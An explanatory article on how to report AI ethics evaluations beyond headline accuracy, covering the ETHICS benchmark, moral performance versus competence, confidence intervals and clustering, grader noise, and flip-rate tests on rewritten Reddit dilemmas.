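# Reporting standards for AI ethics evaluations beyond headline accuracy

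## What does a single ethics score leave out?

An ethics evaluation presents an AI model with morally loaded cases and scores its verdicts, reasoning or actions. Most of the models are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary prose. Most of the cases are short stories about everyday events, such as somebody breaking a promise or keeping too much change at a till. Researchers run these tests because people already ask language models for moral advice and companies have started to let the models act on users' behalf. Those who publish the results often give a single figure, the share of cases the model got right.

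This figure is the headline accuracy. Behind it lie two lists of answers. One holds the model's verdicts, such as "wrong" or "not wrong", one for each case. The other holds the labels, the answers that count as correct, and a label is usually the majority judgement of the people whom the test's makers asked. With n cases, verdicts v₁ … vₙ and labels y₁ … yₙ,

accuracy = (number of cases i for which vᵢ = yᵢ) / n

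so that 80% on 400 cases means 320 matches. What a match is worth depends on how the test's makers chose the cases and whom they asked.

### The ETHICS benchmark

The standard historical example is ETHICS, a benchmark (a fixed, public set of items on which anyone can compare models) with more than 130,000 examples. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, built it around five tasks:

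- In commonsense morality, a narrator tells what he or she did, and the model says whether the act was clearly wrong.
- In deontology, the ethics of duties and rules, the model says whether an excuse for refusing a request is reasonable, or whether a supposed duty really belongs to a role such as teacher.
- In justice, the model says whether somebody has given a reasonable ground for treating a person differently, or for claiming that a person deserves something.
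- In virtue ethics, the model says whether a character trait, such as "honest" or "rude", fits a person's behaviour.
- In utilitarianism, the model ranks situations by how pleasant they are for the person in them.

One deontology item begins with the request "Could you walk my dog now?" Replying that the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago is a reasonable excuse, but replying that the neighbours do not walk their dog is not.

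Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote most of the cases, and other workers then relabelled them. For commonsense morality, deontology and justice, Hendrycks and colleagues kept a case only if at least four out of five workers agreed. The longer commonsense stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person posting was in the wrong, and each story needed at least 100 votes with 95% on one side. An ETHICS label therefore reflects a strong consensus among English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and the main test deliberately leaves out cases that divide people. When ten workers in India labelled each of the short commonsense cases, their majority matched the existing labels 93.9% of the time; Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that idioms and misunderstandings explained many of the mismatches. Some philosophers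 reject the whole approach. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), for example, argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that nobody can build a benchmark of how ethical a system is.

Scores on ETHICS have risen a lot. In 2020, the best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0% across the five tasks after training on ETHICS examples. It averaged 47.9% on a harder test set that excluded the easy cases. Random guessing would have averaged 24.2%, which is below 50% because three of the tasks give credit only when a model gets every case in a related group right.

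Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, selected 500 ETHICS items, 100 for each task, collected fresh labels from three people per item and put the same items to seven models. Three models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. The human annotators agreed with one another on 88.1%. The first figure compares a model with a majority and the second compares individuals, so the second is not a ceiling for the first. With three annotators and two possible answers, a pairwise agreement of 88.1% implies that about 18% of items split two to one, and that an average annotator sides with the majority on about 94%. Part of that 94% comes from the annotator's own vote, which counts toward the majority. The models may still have room to improve, but only by a few points.

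Smaller and older models can also reach high scores. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), a method for drawing answers out of a model without human supervision raised the score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 67% to 96% on the commonsense task.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Studies differ in how they interpret a single ethics score. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, treats higher accuracy on the commonsense task as a sign of "stronger ethical alignment and more reliable moral reasoning". That accuracy covers only the cases on which a model gave a definite answer, so a model could raise its score by declining the hard ones. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), a comparison of ways to prompt models on moral questions, makes a narrower claim. It sets out to measure observable judgements, their stability and refusals,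 and states that it does not show that a model has a moral framework of its own.

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in February 2026, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model shows moral performance when it produces morally appropriate outputs for any reason, and moral competence when it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations. Headline accuracy measures performance, but Haas and colleagues argue that people need to know about competence to predict a model's future behaviour, decide how far the public should trust it, or credit it with moral capacities at all. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where the co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, gives the allocation of organ transplants as an example of a decision in which a model's moral competence would matter.

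Haas and colleagues see three obstacles to testing for competence. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. The well-known test questions are on the internet together with experts' commentary, so both are likely to be in the models' training data. As a remedy, May describes using new questions that no model has seen and that prevent a model from guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. May also points to brittleness as a warning sign. In one case that the *Nature* paper cites, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

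The second obstacle is moral multidimensionality. A moral decision depends on many considerations, some moral and some not, and their weight shifts with the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A test of competence therefore has to vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details, to check that a model responds to the relevant ones and only those.

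Unlike the other two obstacles, the third, moral pluralism, is one that no clever test can remove, according to UAB Reporter. Norms differ between cultures and areas of life, but companies offer the same model worldwide, so no single set of labels can be right for all of its users. Haas and colleagues suggest that the answer may be an international effort to write evaluations for particular cultures. May does not think that current systems have moral competence, though he allows that future ones might.

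An ethics test contains a few hundred or a few thousand cases, and expecting a model to do as well on other cases means guessing what its verdicts depend on. A sceptic who says that only the correctness of the verdicts matters would be right if the test contained every case the model will ever meet. Because it doesn't, there is reason to assess competence as well as performance, even without a theory of machine understanding.

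An underlying reason for a verdict needs a testable definition, such as a feature of the case that changes the verdict when it is changed. Suppose a model judges that it was wrong to borrow a neighbour's car without asking. A researcher adds that the neighbour had offered the car, changes nothing else, and runs the case again. If the verdict changes, the lack of consent was an underlying reason. This test can miss a reason when a case involves more than one wrong. If a man steals from his aunt and then lies to her about it, removing the lie leaves the verdict unchanged, even though the lie may have contributed to it.

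A shortcut cue is a morally irrelevant feature that happens to correlate with the label in the test set. Models' verdicts can depend surprisingly heavily on irrelevant features. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found models highly sensitive to renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues gave a small model a sentence whose narrator advises a woman to undergo sterilisation "to improve the gene pool". The model assigned a 55% probability that this was clearly wrong with the name Lauren in the sentence, but 46% with the name Ruth, which was enough to reverse the verdict.

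Asking a model for its reasons yields a different kind of evidence, though it may look easier. Machidon and colleagues had people and models choose which principles each act they judged wrong had violated, from a list of ten that included harm, veracity and justice. They measured the overlap between two choices as the number of principles in both divided by the number in either. On the commonsense items, overlap averaged 0.35 between a person and a model and 0.69 among the three leading models. Two human annotators overlapped by only 0.42, so much of the disagreement between people and models also exists among people. The reasons a model states may also differ from its underlying ones. Machidon and colleagues say their data cannot show whether the stated reasons had any part in producing the model's verdict.

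### What evaluations have measured so far

Few researchers have looked for the reasons behind models' verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers, published between 2020 and mid-2025, that evaluate the moral competence of language models, whatever term they use for it. All but one examine verdicts. The table shows how many papers did other things as well; one paper can appear in several rows.

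| What the papers did | Papers | Share of 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 | 75% |
| Collected justifications for the verdicts | 33 | 48% |
| Checked consistency over similar cases or repeated questions | 28 | 41% |
| Judged the quality of the reasoning | 27 | 39% |
| Tested whether the model weighs the morally relevant features | 23 | 33% |
| Tested whether a user can steer the model towards another moral outlook | 13 | 19% |
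| Asked whether a verdict is reasonable, whatever the reference answer | 10 | 15% |
| Tested whether the model knows when it needs more information | 3 | 4% |
| Tested whether the justification is what the verdict rests on | 0 | 0% |

The last row bears most directly on competence. A third of the papers test something related, which is how models weigh the features of a case, though some do so only implicitly, by measuring how answers change when the scenario varies.

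Snoswell and colleagues also object that nearly all the cases have the relevant facts already picked out, because whoever writes a three-sentence dilemma includes what matters and drops the rest. An AI adviser or agent has to notice moral issues for itself in a long, untidy record, and they found only one paper that tested anything like this. Of the 69 papers, 66 used fixed sets of cases, which may have been in newer models' training data.

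They would also stop scoring models against a single correct answer. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, and that combining their judgements into one label requires a choice that the judgements themselves don't settle. They would instead test whether a model stays within the range of acceptable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. The objection applies less to ETHICS than to tests built on dilemmas, because ETHICS excludes cases on which its annotators disagreed. As a result, an ETHICS score doesn't show how a model behaves where people are divided, and those may be the cases on which users most want advice.

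Even on clear cases, a test may measure something other than its name suggests. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) argue in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* that this is true of three of the benchmark's five tasks. The deontology items test whether a model can apply everyday rules, but a utilitarian may also accept rules because following them has the best results. The theories differ on why a rule holds, which no item tests. The virtue ethics items test whether a model can recognize traits such as honesty, but every moral theory has room for character traits. The utilitarianism items are about pleasantness, but only hedonists, one school of utilitarians, consider pleasantness the whole of well-being.

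Both critics, who trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 randomly chosen prompts from each of the three tasks. They disagreed with the workers' label on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs. They also found that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts lacked the context needed to answer them properly. A further 18% of the deontology prompts could be answered without any ethics, just by knowing what is physically impossible. Machidon and colleagues found the same problem, and chose their 500 items partly to avoid cases that a model can solve from factual plausibility or single words.

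These samples are small and reflect the judgement of two people. The complaint about theories applies more to the names of the tasks than to the scores, because Hendrycks and colleagues set out to test whether models can predict widely shared judgements, which a model can do without using any theory. The disputed labels matter more. A model that always gave the two philosophers' answer would score 81% on their sample of utilitarianism pairs. A model that scored 95% on the same pairs would have to match the workers' answers on most of the disputed ones, and its extra 14 points would be evidence of moral insight only if the workers were right.

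### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows what accuracy leaves out. A test has 400 short cases in which someone takes a thing that belongs to another person. The morally relevant fact is whether the owner agreed, so the label is "wrong" in the 200 cases where the owner did not agree and "not wrong" in the 200 where the owner did. Each case also uses either a harsh verb, such as "grabbed", or a mild one, such as "took". The people who wrote the test tended to use harsh verbs when they described a wrong. As a result, 160 of the "wrong" cases have a harsh verb and 160 of the "not wrong" cases have a mild one, so the verb matches the label in 320 of the 400 cases.

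Model P bases its answers on whether the owner consented, but it misreads a fifth of the cases, 40 of each kind, and errs as often with harsh verbs as with mild ones. Model Q ignores consent and answers "wrong" whenever the verb is harsh and "not wrong" whenever it is mild.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict "wrong" in the 200 cases with the label "wrong" | 160 | 160 |
| Verdict "wrong" in the 200 cases with the label "not wrong" | 40 | 40 |
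| Headline accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Besides accuracy, the two models share every other statistic that a researcher can compute from these counts, including the rate of false accusations and Cohen's kappa (here 0.6), which measures agreement corrected for chance. A larger test of the same kind would not distinguish the models either, since it would only make the 80% accuracy figure more certain.

If both models are given the new case "My brother told me to take his umbrella, so I grabbed it and ran for the bus", P will probably answer "not wrong". Q will answer "wrong", as it will whenever a writer describes an innocent act in rough words. P has imperfect moral competence, while Q has only performance. Real models rarely fit either type exactly. They may base their verdicts on relevant facts in some cases and on cues in others, which makes the score even harder to interpret.

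Researchers have proposed six kinds of measure to set beside the accuracy figure:

- A confidence interval gives the range of true scores that fit the result, given that the 400 cases are only a sample of the cases somebody might have written.
- Consistency under perturbation is the degree to which verdicts stay the same when a researcher changes only the wording or format of a case, and change when a morally relevant fact does.
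- Agreement with the human judgement distribution compares the spread of a model's answers with the proportions in which a group of people choose each verdict, where accuracy takes account of the majority alone.
- Calibration is the match between the confidence that a model states, or that a researcher measures in it, and how often it is right.
- Disaggregated results are separate scores for different kinds of case, groups of people, languages or formats.
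- An out-of-distribution split is a set of test cases that differ in a known way from those behind the main score or the training, such as cases of taking in which harsh verbs no longer go with wrongdoing.

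## How much of a difference between two scores is noise?

Machidon and colleagues tested models on 500 ETHICS items, and the top three scored within 0.6 percentage points of one another, a gap of about three items. A different set of 500 items, or a second run on the same ones, might well have reversed their order. A confidence interval estimates how large this uncertainty is.

### The standard error of a score

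Imagine a very large supply of cases of the same kind, and call the share that a model would get right in the whole supply its true accuracy. Each set of 400 cases from the supply will give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical distance between such a score and the true accuracy. For a share p of correct verdicts in n independent cases,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that gets 320 of 400 cases right has p = 0.8, so its standard error is √(0.16 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.9 points, to each side of the score, from 76.1% to 83.9%. The "95%" means that if researchers drew many sets of 400 cases and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beneath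 every score, together with the number of questions.

Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many cases, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. On the 500 ETHICS items, each model's interval is about ±2.8 points, more than four times the gap between the best and worst models.

### Several variants of one scenario

The formula holds only for independent cases, but ethics tests often include several versions of the same scenario. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), for example, uses a base version of each scenario and three variations. A model that misjudges one version will often misjudge the others, so a fourth version adds less information than a new scenario would.

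The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the results within a scenario are. It is 0 if success on one variant has no bearing on success on another, and 1 if all the variants of a scenario stand or fall together. With m variants per scenario,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

and the variance, which is the square of the standard error, grows by this factor. If the 400 cases are 100 scenarios in 4 variants and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The standard error rises from 2 points to 3.2 and the interval from ±3.9 to ±6.2. The 400 cases are then worth 160 independent ones.

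Measured values of ρ vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found about 0.74 for school maths problems that differed only in details such as names and numbers, using one small model from 2024, and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. Moral scenarios that differ in a name or a detail look more like the maths problems, so 0.5 may not be a pessimistic guess. But ρ can also be negative. If two nearly identical cases have opposite labels, a model that answers "wrong" to everything always gets exactly one right.

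Evaluators can estimate the effect from their own results. Miller's clustered standard error takes the ordinary variance and adds a term for each pair of cases from the same scenario. The term is positive when the model scored above its average on both cases or below it on both. Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one on one reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger on another. The method needs a fair number of scenarios. When Qiu used a related method that resamples whole templates, the intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, but only 85% with 10. When there are too few templates, Qiu suggests taking ρ from earlier results on similar questions.

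### Two models on the same cases

Suppose an old model scores 80% on 400 independent cases and a new model scores 84% on the same cases. A reader who has only the two percentages would calculate the standard error of the difference as √(2.0² + 1.8²) = 2.7 points. The new model's lead is then 4 ± 5.3 points (95% confidence interval), so it may not be better at all.

A paired comparison uses the case-by-case results as well:

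| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 308 | 12 |
| Old model wrong | 28 | 52 |

The difference in score between the two models is +1 in 28 cases, −1 in 12 and 0 in the other 360. Its variance is therefore 40/400 − 0.04² = 0.098, and the standard error of the mean difference is √(0.098 / 400), or 1.6 points. The lead is now 4 ± 3.1 points, which excludes zero. The interval is narrower because the two models tend to fail on the same cases. If their errors were independent, there would be about 118 disagreements instead of 40, and the interval would go back to ±5.3. When the cases include variants of one scenario, the differences also need the cluster correction.

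Comparing the three models item by item does not establish their ranking on ETHICS. The best model got three more items right than the worst. Even if those were the only items on which the two disagreed, two equally good models that disagreed on three items would have all three go to one or the other one time in four.

Evaluators can use the same arithmetic to work out how many cases they need before writing any. Miller calculates that an evaluation needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference, if the two models' scores correlate at 0.5 and the evaluator has access to each model's probability of answering correctly. On those assumptions, 400 cases would be enough only for differences of about 4.7 points or more.

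### Intervals for small tests

The multiplier 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against relying on the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model gets 20 out of 20 cases right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's true accuracy were certain to be 100%. At 19 out of 20, the 95% interval extends above 100%. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

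They recommend the Wilson interval, among others. With z = 1.96,

Wilson interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a score of 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%, and for 19 out of 20, from 76% to 99%. The same method applies to the two philosophers who disagreed with the ETHICS label on 19 of 100 utilitarianism pairs. The share of labels they would consider wrong could be from 12.5% to 28%. Bowyer and colleagues' other main suggestion is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and updates on the results. It is easier to extend to clustered and paired cases, where they found that the usual formulas also give intervals that are too narrow in small tests.

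Miller recommends the central limit theorem and considers the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, unnecessary in ordinary cases. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the theorem works for thousands of questions, but say nobody can know in advance how many are enough, and that the alternatives take no extra effort. They also found that the bootstrap fails in small tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) supports them. In its simulations with 15 cases, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value 69% of the time and Wilson intervals 96%. On real evaluation data the bootstrap did better, at 86%.

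The choice of interval hardly matters for a headline accuracy on 400 cases, where the Wilson interval is 75.8% to 83.6%, about 0.3 points lower than the ordinary one. It matters a lot when someone splits the 400 cases into groups of 20.

### What an ordinary interval leaves out

Scores can vary even when the cases stay the same. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different verdict on a second run. The score can also change with the wording of the prompt and, if the model answers in free text, with how a person or another model interprets the answer.

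| Source of variation | Does an ordinary interval from one run include it? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of cases | Yes, if the cases are independent | More scenarios |
| Repeated sampling of the model's answers | Yes, mixed in with the choice of cases | More cases or more runs |
| A prompt that raises or lowers scores across the board | No | More prompts |
| A grader who is strict or lenient across the board | No | More graders |

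Running each case several times and averaging the results removes some of the noise from repeated sampling. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the cases, two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of cases. An interval that treats four runs of 400 cases as 1,600 separate cases would be too narrow. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to make the runs agree. The model would then always get right a case it had got right 60% of the time, and always get wrong a case it had got right 40% of the time, so the variation between runs would become variation between cases.

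Adding cases does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompt or grader. Suppose the choice of prompt typically moves the whole score by 2 points. With 400 cases, if the ordinary standard error is also 2 points, the full standard error is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points. With 40,000 cases, the ordinary standard error falls to 0.2 points, but the full standard error is still 2.0. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in a safety test and a test of political ideology. In the safety test, where three models graded answers from four leading models of late 2025, the choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three graders would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times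 the cost.

Graders can also introduce error into ethics scores. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used a small model to sort free-text answers into verdicts. In a check of 59 answers, the average kappa between the model and the human annotators was 0.41, compared with 0.59 among the humans. Even random grading errors can shift a score. If a grader misreads one verdict in ten at random, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will score about 74%, and the interval around 74% will usually exclude the true figure. Some model graders also give the same answer different scores when they grade it again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same answers 50 times, and this inconsistency accounted for 45% of the variance in their scores.

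Researchers differ on how much repeated runs help. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that randomness in the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On a test of 164 programming problems, for two models scoring around 50%, the smallest detectable difference was about 11 points with an unpaired comparison, 8 with a paired one, and 2 to 4 with a paired one that averaged repeated runs. Messing found that on multiple-choice questions, repeats added hardly any information and most of the uncertainty came from the questions. The findings are compatible because Messing was estimating an average score and Wang a difference. Subtracting one model's results from the other's cancels much of the effect of question difficulty, which both models share, but not the randomness in their answers. An evaluator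 with a fixed budget should therefore add questions when estimating a single score, and consider adding runs when comparing two models.

A generalized linear mixed model can estimate several sources of variation together by giving each case its own difficulty. Some ethics studies already use a similar approach. For example, *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared statistical models that let moral scenarios and repeated runs vary separately. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3, recommends generalized linear mixed models and tests them on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks, none about ethics. The method gave narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

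NIST's *New Report* describes a result from two sets of questions on which models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic questions, they were less consistent on each question. An 80% on an ethics evaluation could likewise come from a model that always fails the same fifth of the cases or from one that is inconsistent on most of them, and a user would want to know which.

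### When nobody drew the cases at random

Ethics cases can't be drawn at random the way a pollster draws names from an electoral register, because there is no list of moral situations. The people who write the cases write whatever occurs to them. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population", but that is an assumption, and most tests did not draw their questions from any larger set. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 27% used convenience samples and only 17% used random or stratified sampling for any part of the test.

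Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to say which of two quantities they are estimating. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on exactly the cases in the test, so the choice of cases adds no uncertainty and the ordinary interval is too wide. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the cases that might have been in the test, and the ordinary interval is valid for it. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator. Wang is stricter and accepts benchmark accuracy only where the particular questions are what matters, as in a driving test with a published list of questions. Few ethics evaluations meet that condition, since users will bring their own problems.

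For hand-written cases, a 95% interval is best read as the range of scores to expect if the same people had kept writing cases in the same way. It doesn't cover cases by other writers. Model Q, the invented model that answers "wrong" whenever the verb is harsh, scores 80%, with an interval of 76.1% to 83.9%. If new writers used harsh verbs equally often for innocent and guilty acts, its accuracy would drop to 50%.

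Psychologists have known about a version of this problem since the 1970s. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment in which two researchers test people on different sets of nouns and verbs and reach opposite, statistically significant conclusions because of the words they happened to pick. Similarly, a comparison of ten stories about theft with ten about broken promises could give a result that depends on the particular stories chosen.

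The interval is still useful as a minimum for the uncertainty, since noise is enough to explain any difference that doesn't exceed it. Evaluators can improve on this minimum by treating all the cases by one writer as a cluster, or by drawing cases at random from a record of what users asked, so that the test samples a real population.

### Intervals and reasons

We can't learn a model's reasons from an interval. Models P and Q, for example, have the same score and therefore the same interval. Evidence about reasons comes from comparing scores, for instance before and after a change of wording, and without intervals readers can mistake noise for a real difference.

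The mathematics benchmark GSM-Symbolic contains 50 versions of each of 100 school problems, with new names and numbers. Its paper reported that 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all of them open and now old, and grouped the versions of each problem together. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, and accounting for this removed half of those 8 results. Because all the models faced the same 100 originals, an unusually easy set could explain why so many did worse on the new versions. However, 100 problems may be too few to detect a small drop, and the other 12 models may have had one.

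An ethics researcher might rename the characters in 100 scenarios and see accuracy fall by 3 points. If 7 verdicts went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, the paired confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 3.5, so the new names may have had no effect on accuracy. Some of the 11 verdicts might even have changed if the researcher had rerun the original scenarios.

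## Does the verdict stay the same when only wording or format changes?

In an invariance test, a researcher makes a change that should not matter morally, such as renaming the characters, leaves the rest of the case alone, and puts both versions to the model. A model that judges by the morally relevant facts should give the same verdict each time. Such a controlled change is a perturbation, and

flip rate = (cases whose verdict changes) / (cases tested)

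Unlike accuracy, the flip rate requires no labels, so researchers can also use it on cases that divide people.

### Flips and the noise floor

The noise floor is the share of verdicts that change when someone runs the identical prompt again. Suppose a model answers "wrong" to a case with probability p under the original wording and q under a new one. Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). An original run and a reworded run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If the rewording has no effect, q equals p, so the two probabilities are equal. With p = 0.9, the verdicts would still differ 18% of the time.

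An evaluator who also reruns the reworded version can calculate what the rewording did:

flip rate − average noise floor of the two versions = (p − q)²

If a model's chance of answering "wrong" is 0.9 with the original wording (p) and 0.6 with the new wording (q), two runs of the same wording will disagree 18% of the time for the original and 48% for the new. The average of these noise floors is 33%. The flip rate, which is how often answers to the two wordings disagree, is 42%. That is only 9 points above the average noise floor, although the new wording lowered the model's chance of answering "wrong" by 30 points. A large shift can therefore produce a flip rate only slightly above the noise floor.

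With enough runs of each version, evaluators can compare the probability of a given verdict across versions. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran each of five paraphrases of a scenario 100 times. They calculated the variance in the verdict's share across paraphrases and subtracted the variance expected from chance alone, p̄(1 − p̄)/100, where p̄ is the average share. If p̄ is 0.5, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

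### Reddit dilemmas retold

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, which Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva published in March 2026, applied the invariance test to 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. Users of this Reddit forum describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2025 or earlier judged whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or whether they needed more information. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had rewritten each post in eleven ways:

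- Three surface edits removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one, such as the weather.
- Two changes of point of view retold the story without the forum's slang, once in the first person and once in the third, about "the main person".
- Six persuasion cues added a remark that might help or hurt the narrator, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

The rewritten posts produced 129,156 judgements, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared each with the majority verdict from three runs of the original post.

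| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the noise. Without the last column, a reader would take DeepSeek V3's 8.2% as a sign that weather reports affect the model's moral judgement. But GPT-4.1's flip rate was almost twice its noise floor, and the floors in the table are probably too high for this comparison. They give the share of posts on which three runs did not all agree, while the flip rate compares one new run with a majority. When a model's verdicts vary between two options, one new run differs from the majority one third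 to two thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. On that basis, the average floor would be about 3% to 6%, and surface edits would have a small effect beyond the noise.

The effect of point of view is well above any of these floors, but its cause is less clear. The original posts were already in the first person, so the "first-person" version mainly replaced the forum's language. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" This version flipped 21.3% of verdicts and the third-person version flipped 27.3%, so most of the effect appeared without any change of narrator. The models also received different instructions and verdict names with each version, so some of the flips may be due to the prompt rather than the story.

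Persuasion cues had a weaker effect, and some had the opposite of their intended effect. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. The original post ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models blamed no one. When it instead ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Over the whole set, self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and a remark that other people disapproved raised it by 4.3.

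Verdicts that spread blame evenly flipped most often. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report flip rates of 54.0% for "no one at fault" and 50.6% for "everyone at fault", compared with 29.8% when the narrator alone was blamed and 8.9% when the other party was. The order is more trustworthy than the numbers, because the paper's figures conflict. It also gives 30.2% for "no one at fault", and its overall flip rate of 12.4% is too low to match the four separate rates. Since 55.6% of original verdicts blamed the other party, those rates imply an average of about 18% or more. Flips were also more common on posts where a model's repeated runs had already disagreed. Many flips were serious for the person asking, since 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

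These results depend on the rewritten posts having kept their moral content. Two reviewers checked 100 of them and agreed that all 100 preserved the central conflict, and 94 passed every check from both. They agreed less about unintended changes, which one found in 19 posts and the other in 8. Their rate of agreement implies that only one post was flagged by both. The problems they disagreed about were small, such as a shift in tone or an awkwardly placed sentence, but a small shift in tone may still change the verdict in a close case.

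### Changing the prompt around the story

The instructions around a case can change the verdict even when the case is word for word the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the four models 100 unaltered posts and asked them to explain first and judge afterwards, whereas the standard prompt asked for the verdict first. This flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where companies usually put their general instructions to a model, flipped 22.5%. The move flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts (95% interval 30% to 49%) and 11% of Claude's (6% to 19%), and these intervals don't overlap even with 100 posts per model.

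Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the form of the prompt matters more than anything in the story. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 100 posts were evenly split among four verdicts, based on GPT-4.1's answers. Half therefore came from the two shared-blame categories, where verdicts change easily and which are much rarer in the full set. Surface edits would probably have flipped more than 7.5% of verdicts on these posts too, and the noise floor would have been higher.

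When the models received only the post, with no instructions or list of verdicts, 55% of the verdicts differed from those under the standard prompt. Some of these differences are errors by the small model that sorted the free-text answers into verdicts. It agreed with the human annotators less than they agreed with each other. In the check sample, which deliberately included many ambiguous answers, it labeled 40% of answers "no verdict", while the annotators labeled 15% to 19% that way. Agreement was much better on the simpler question of whether the answer blamed the narrator, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.90.

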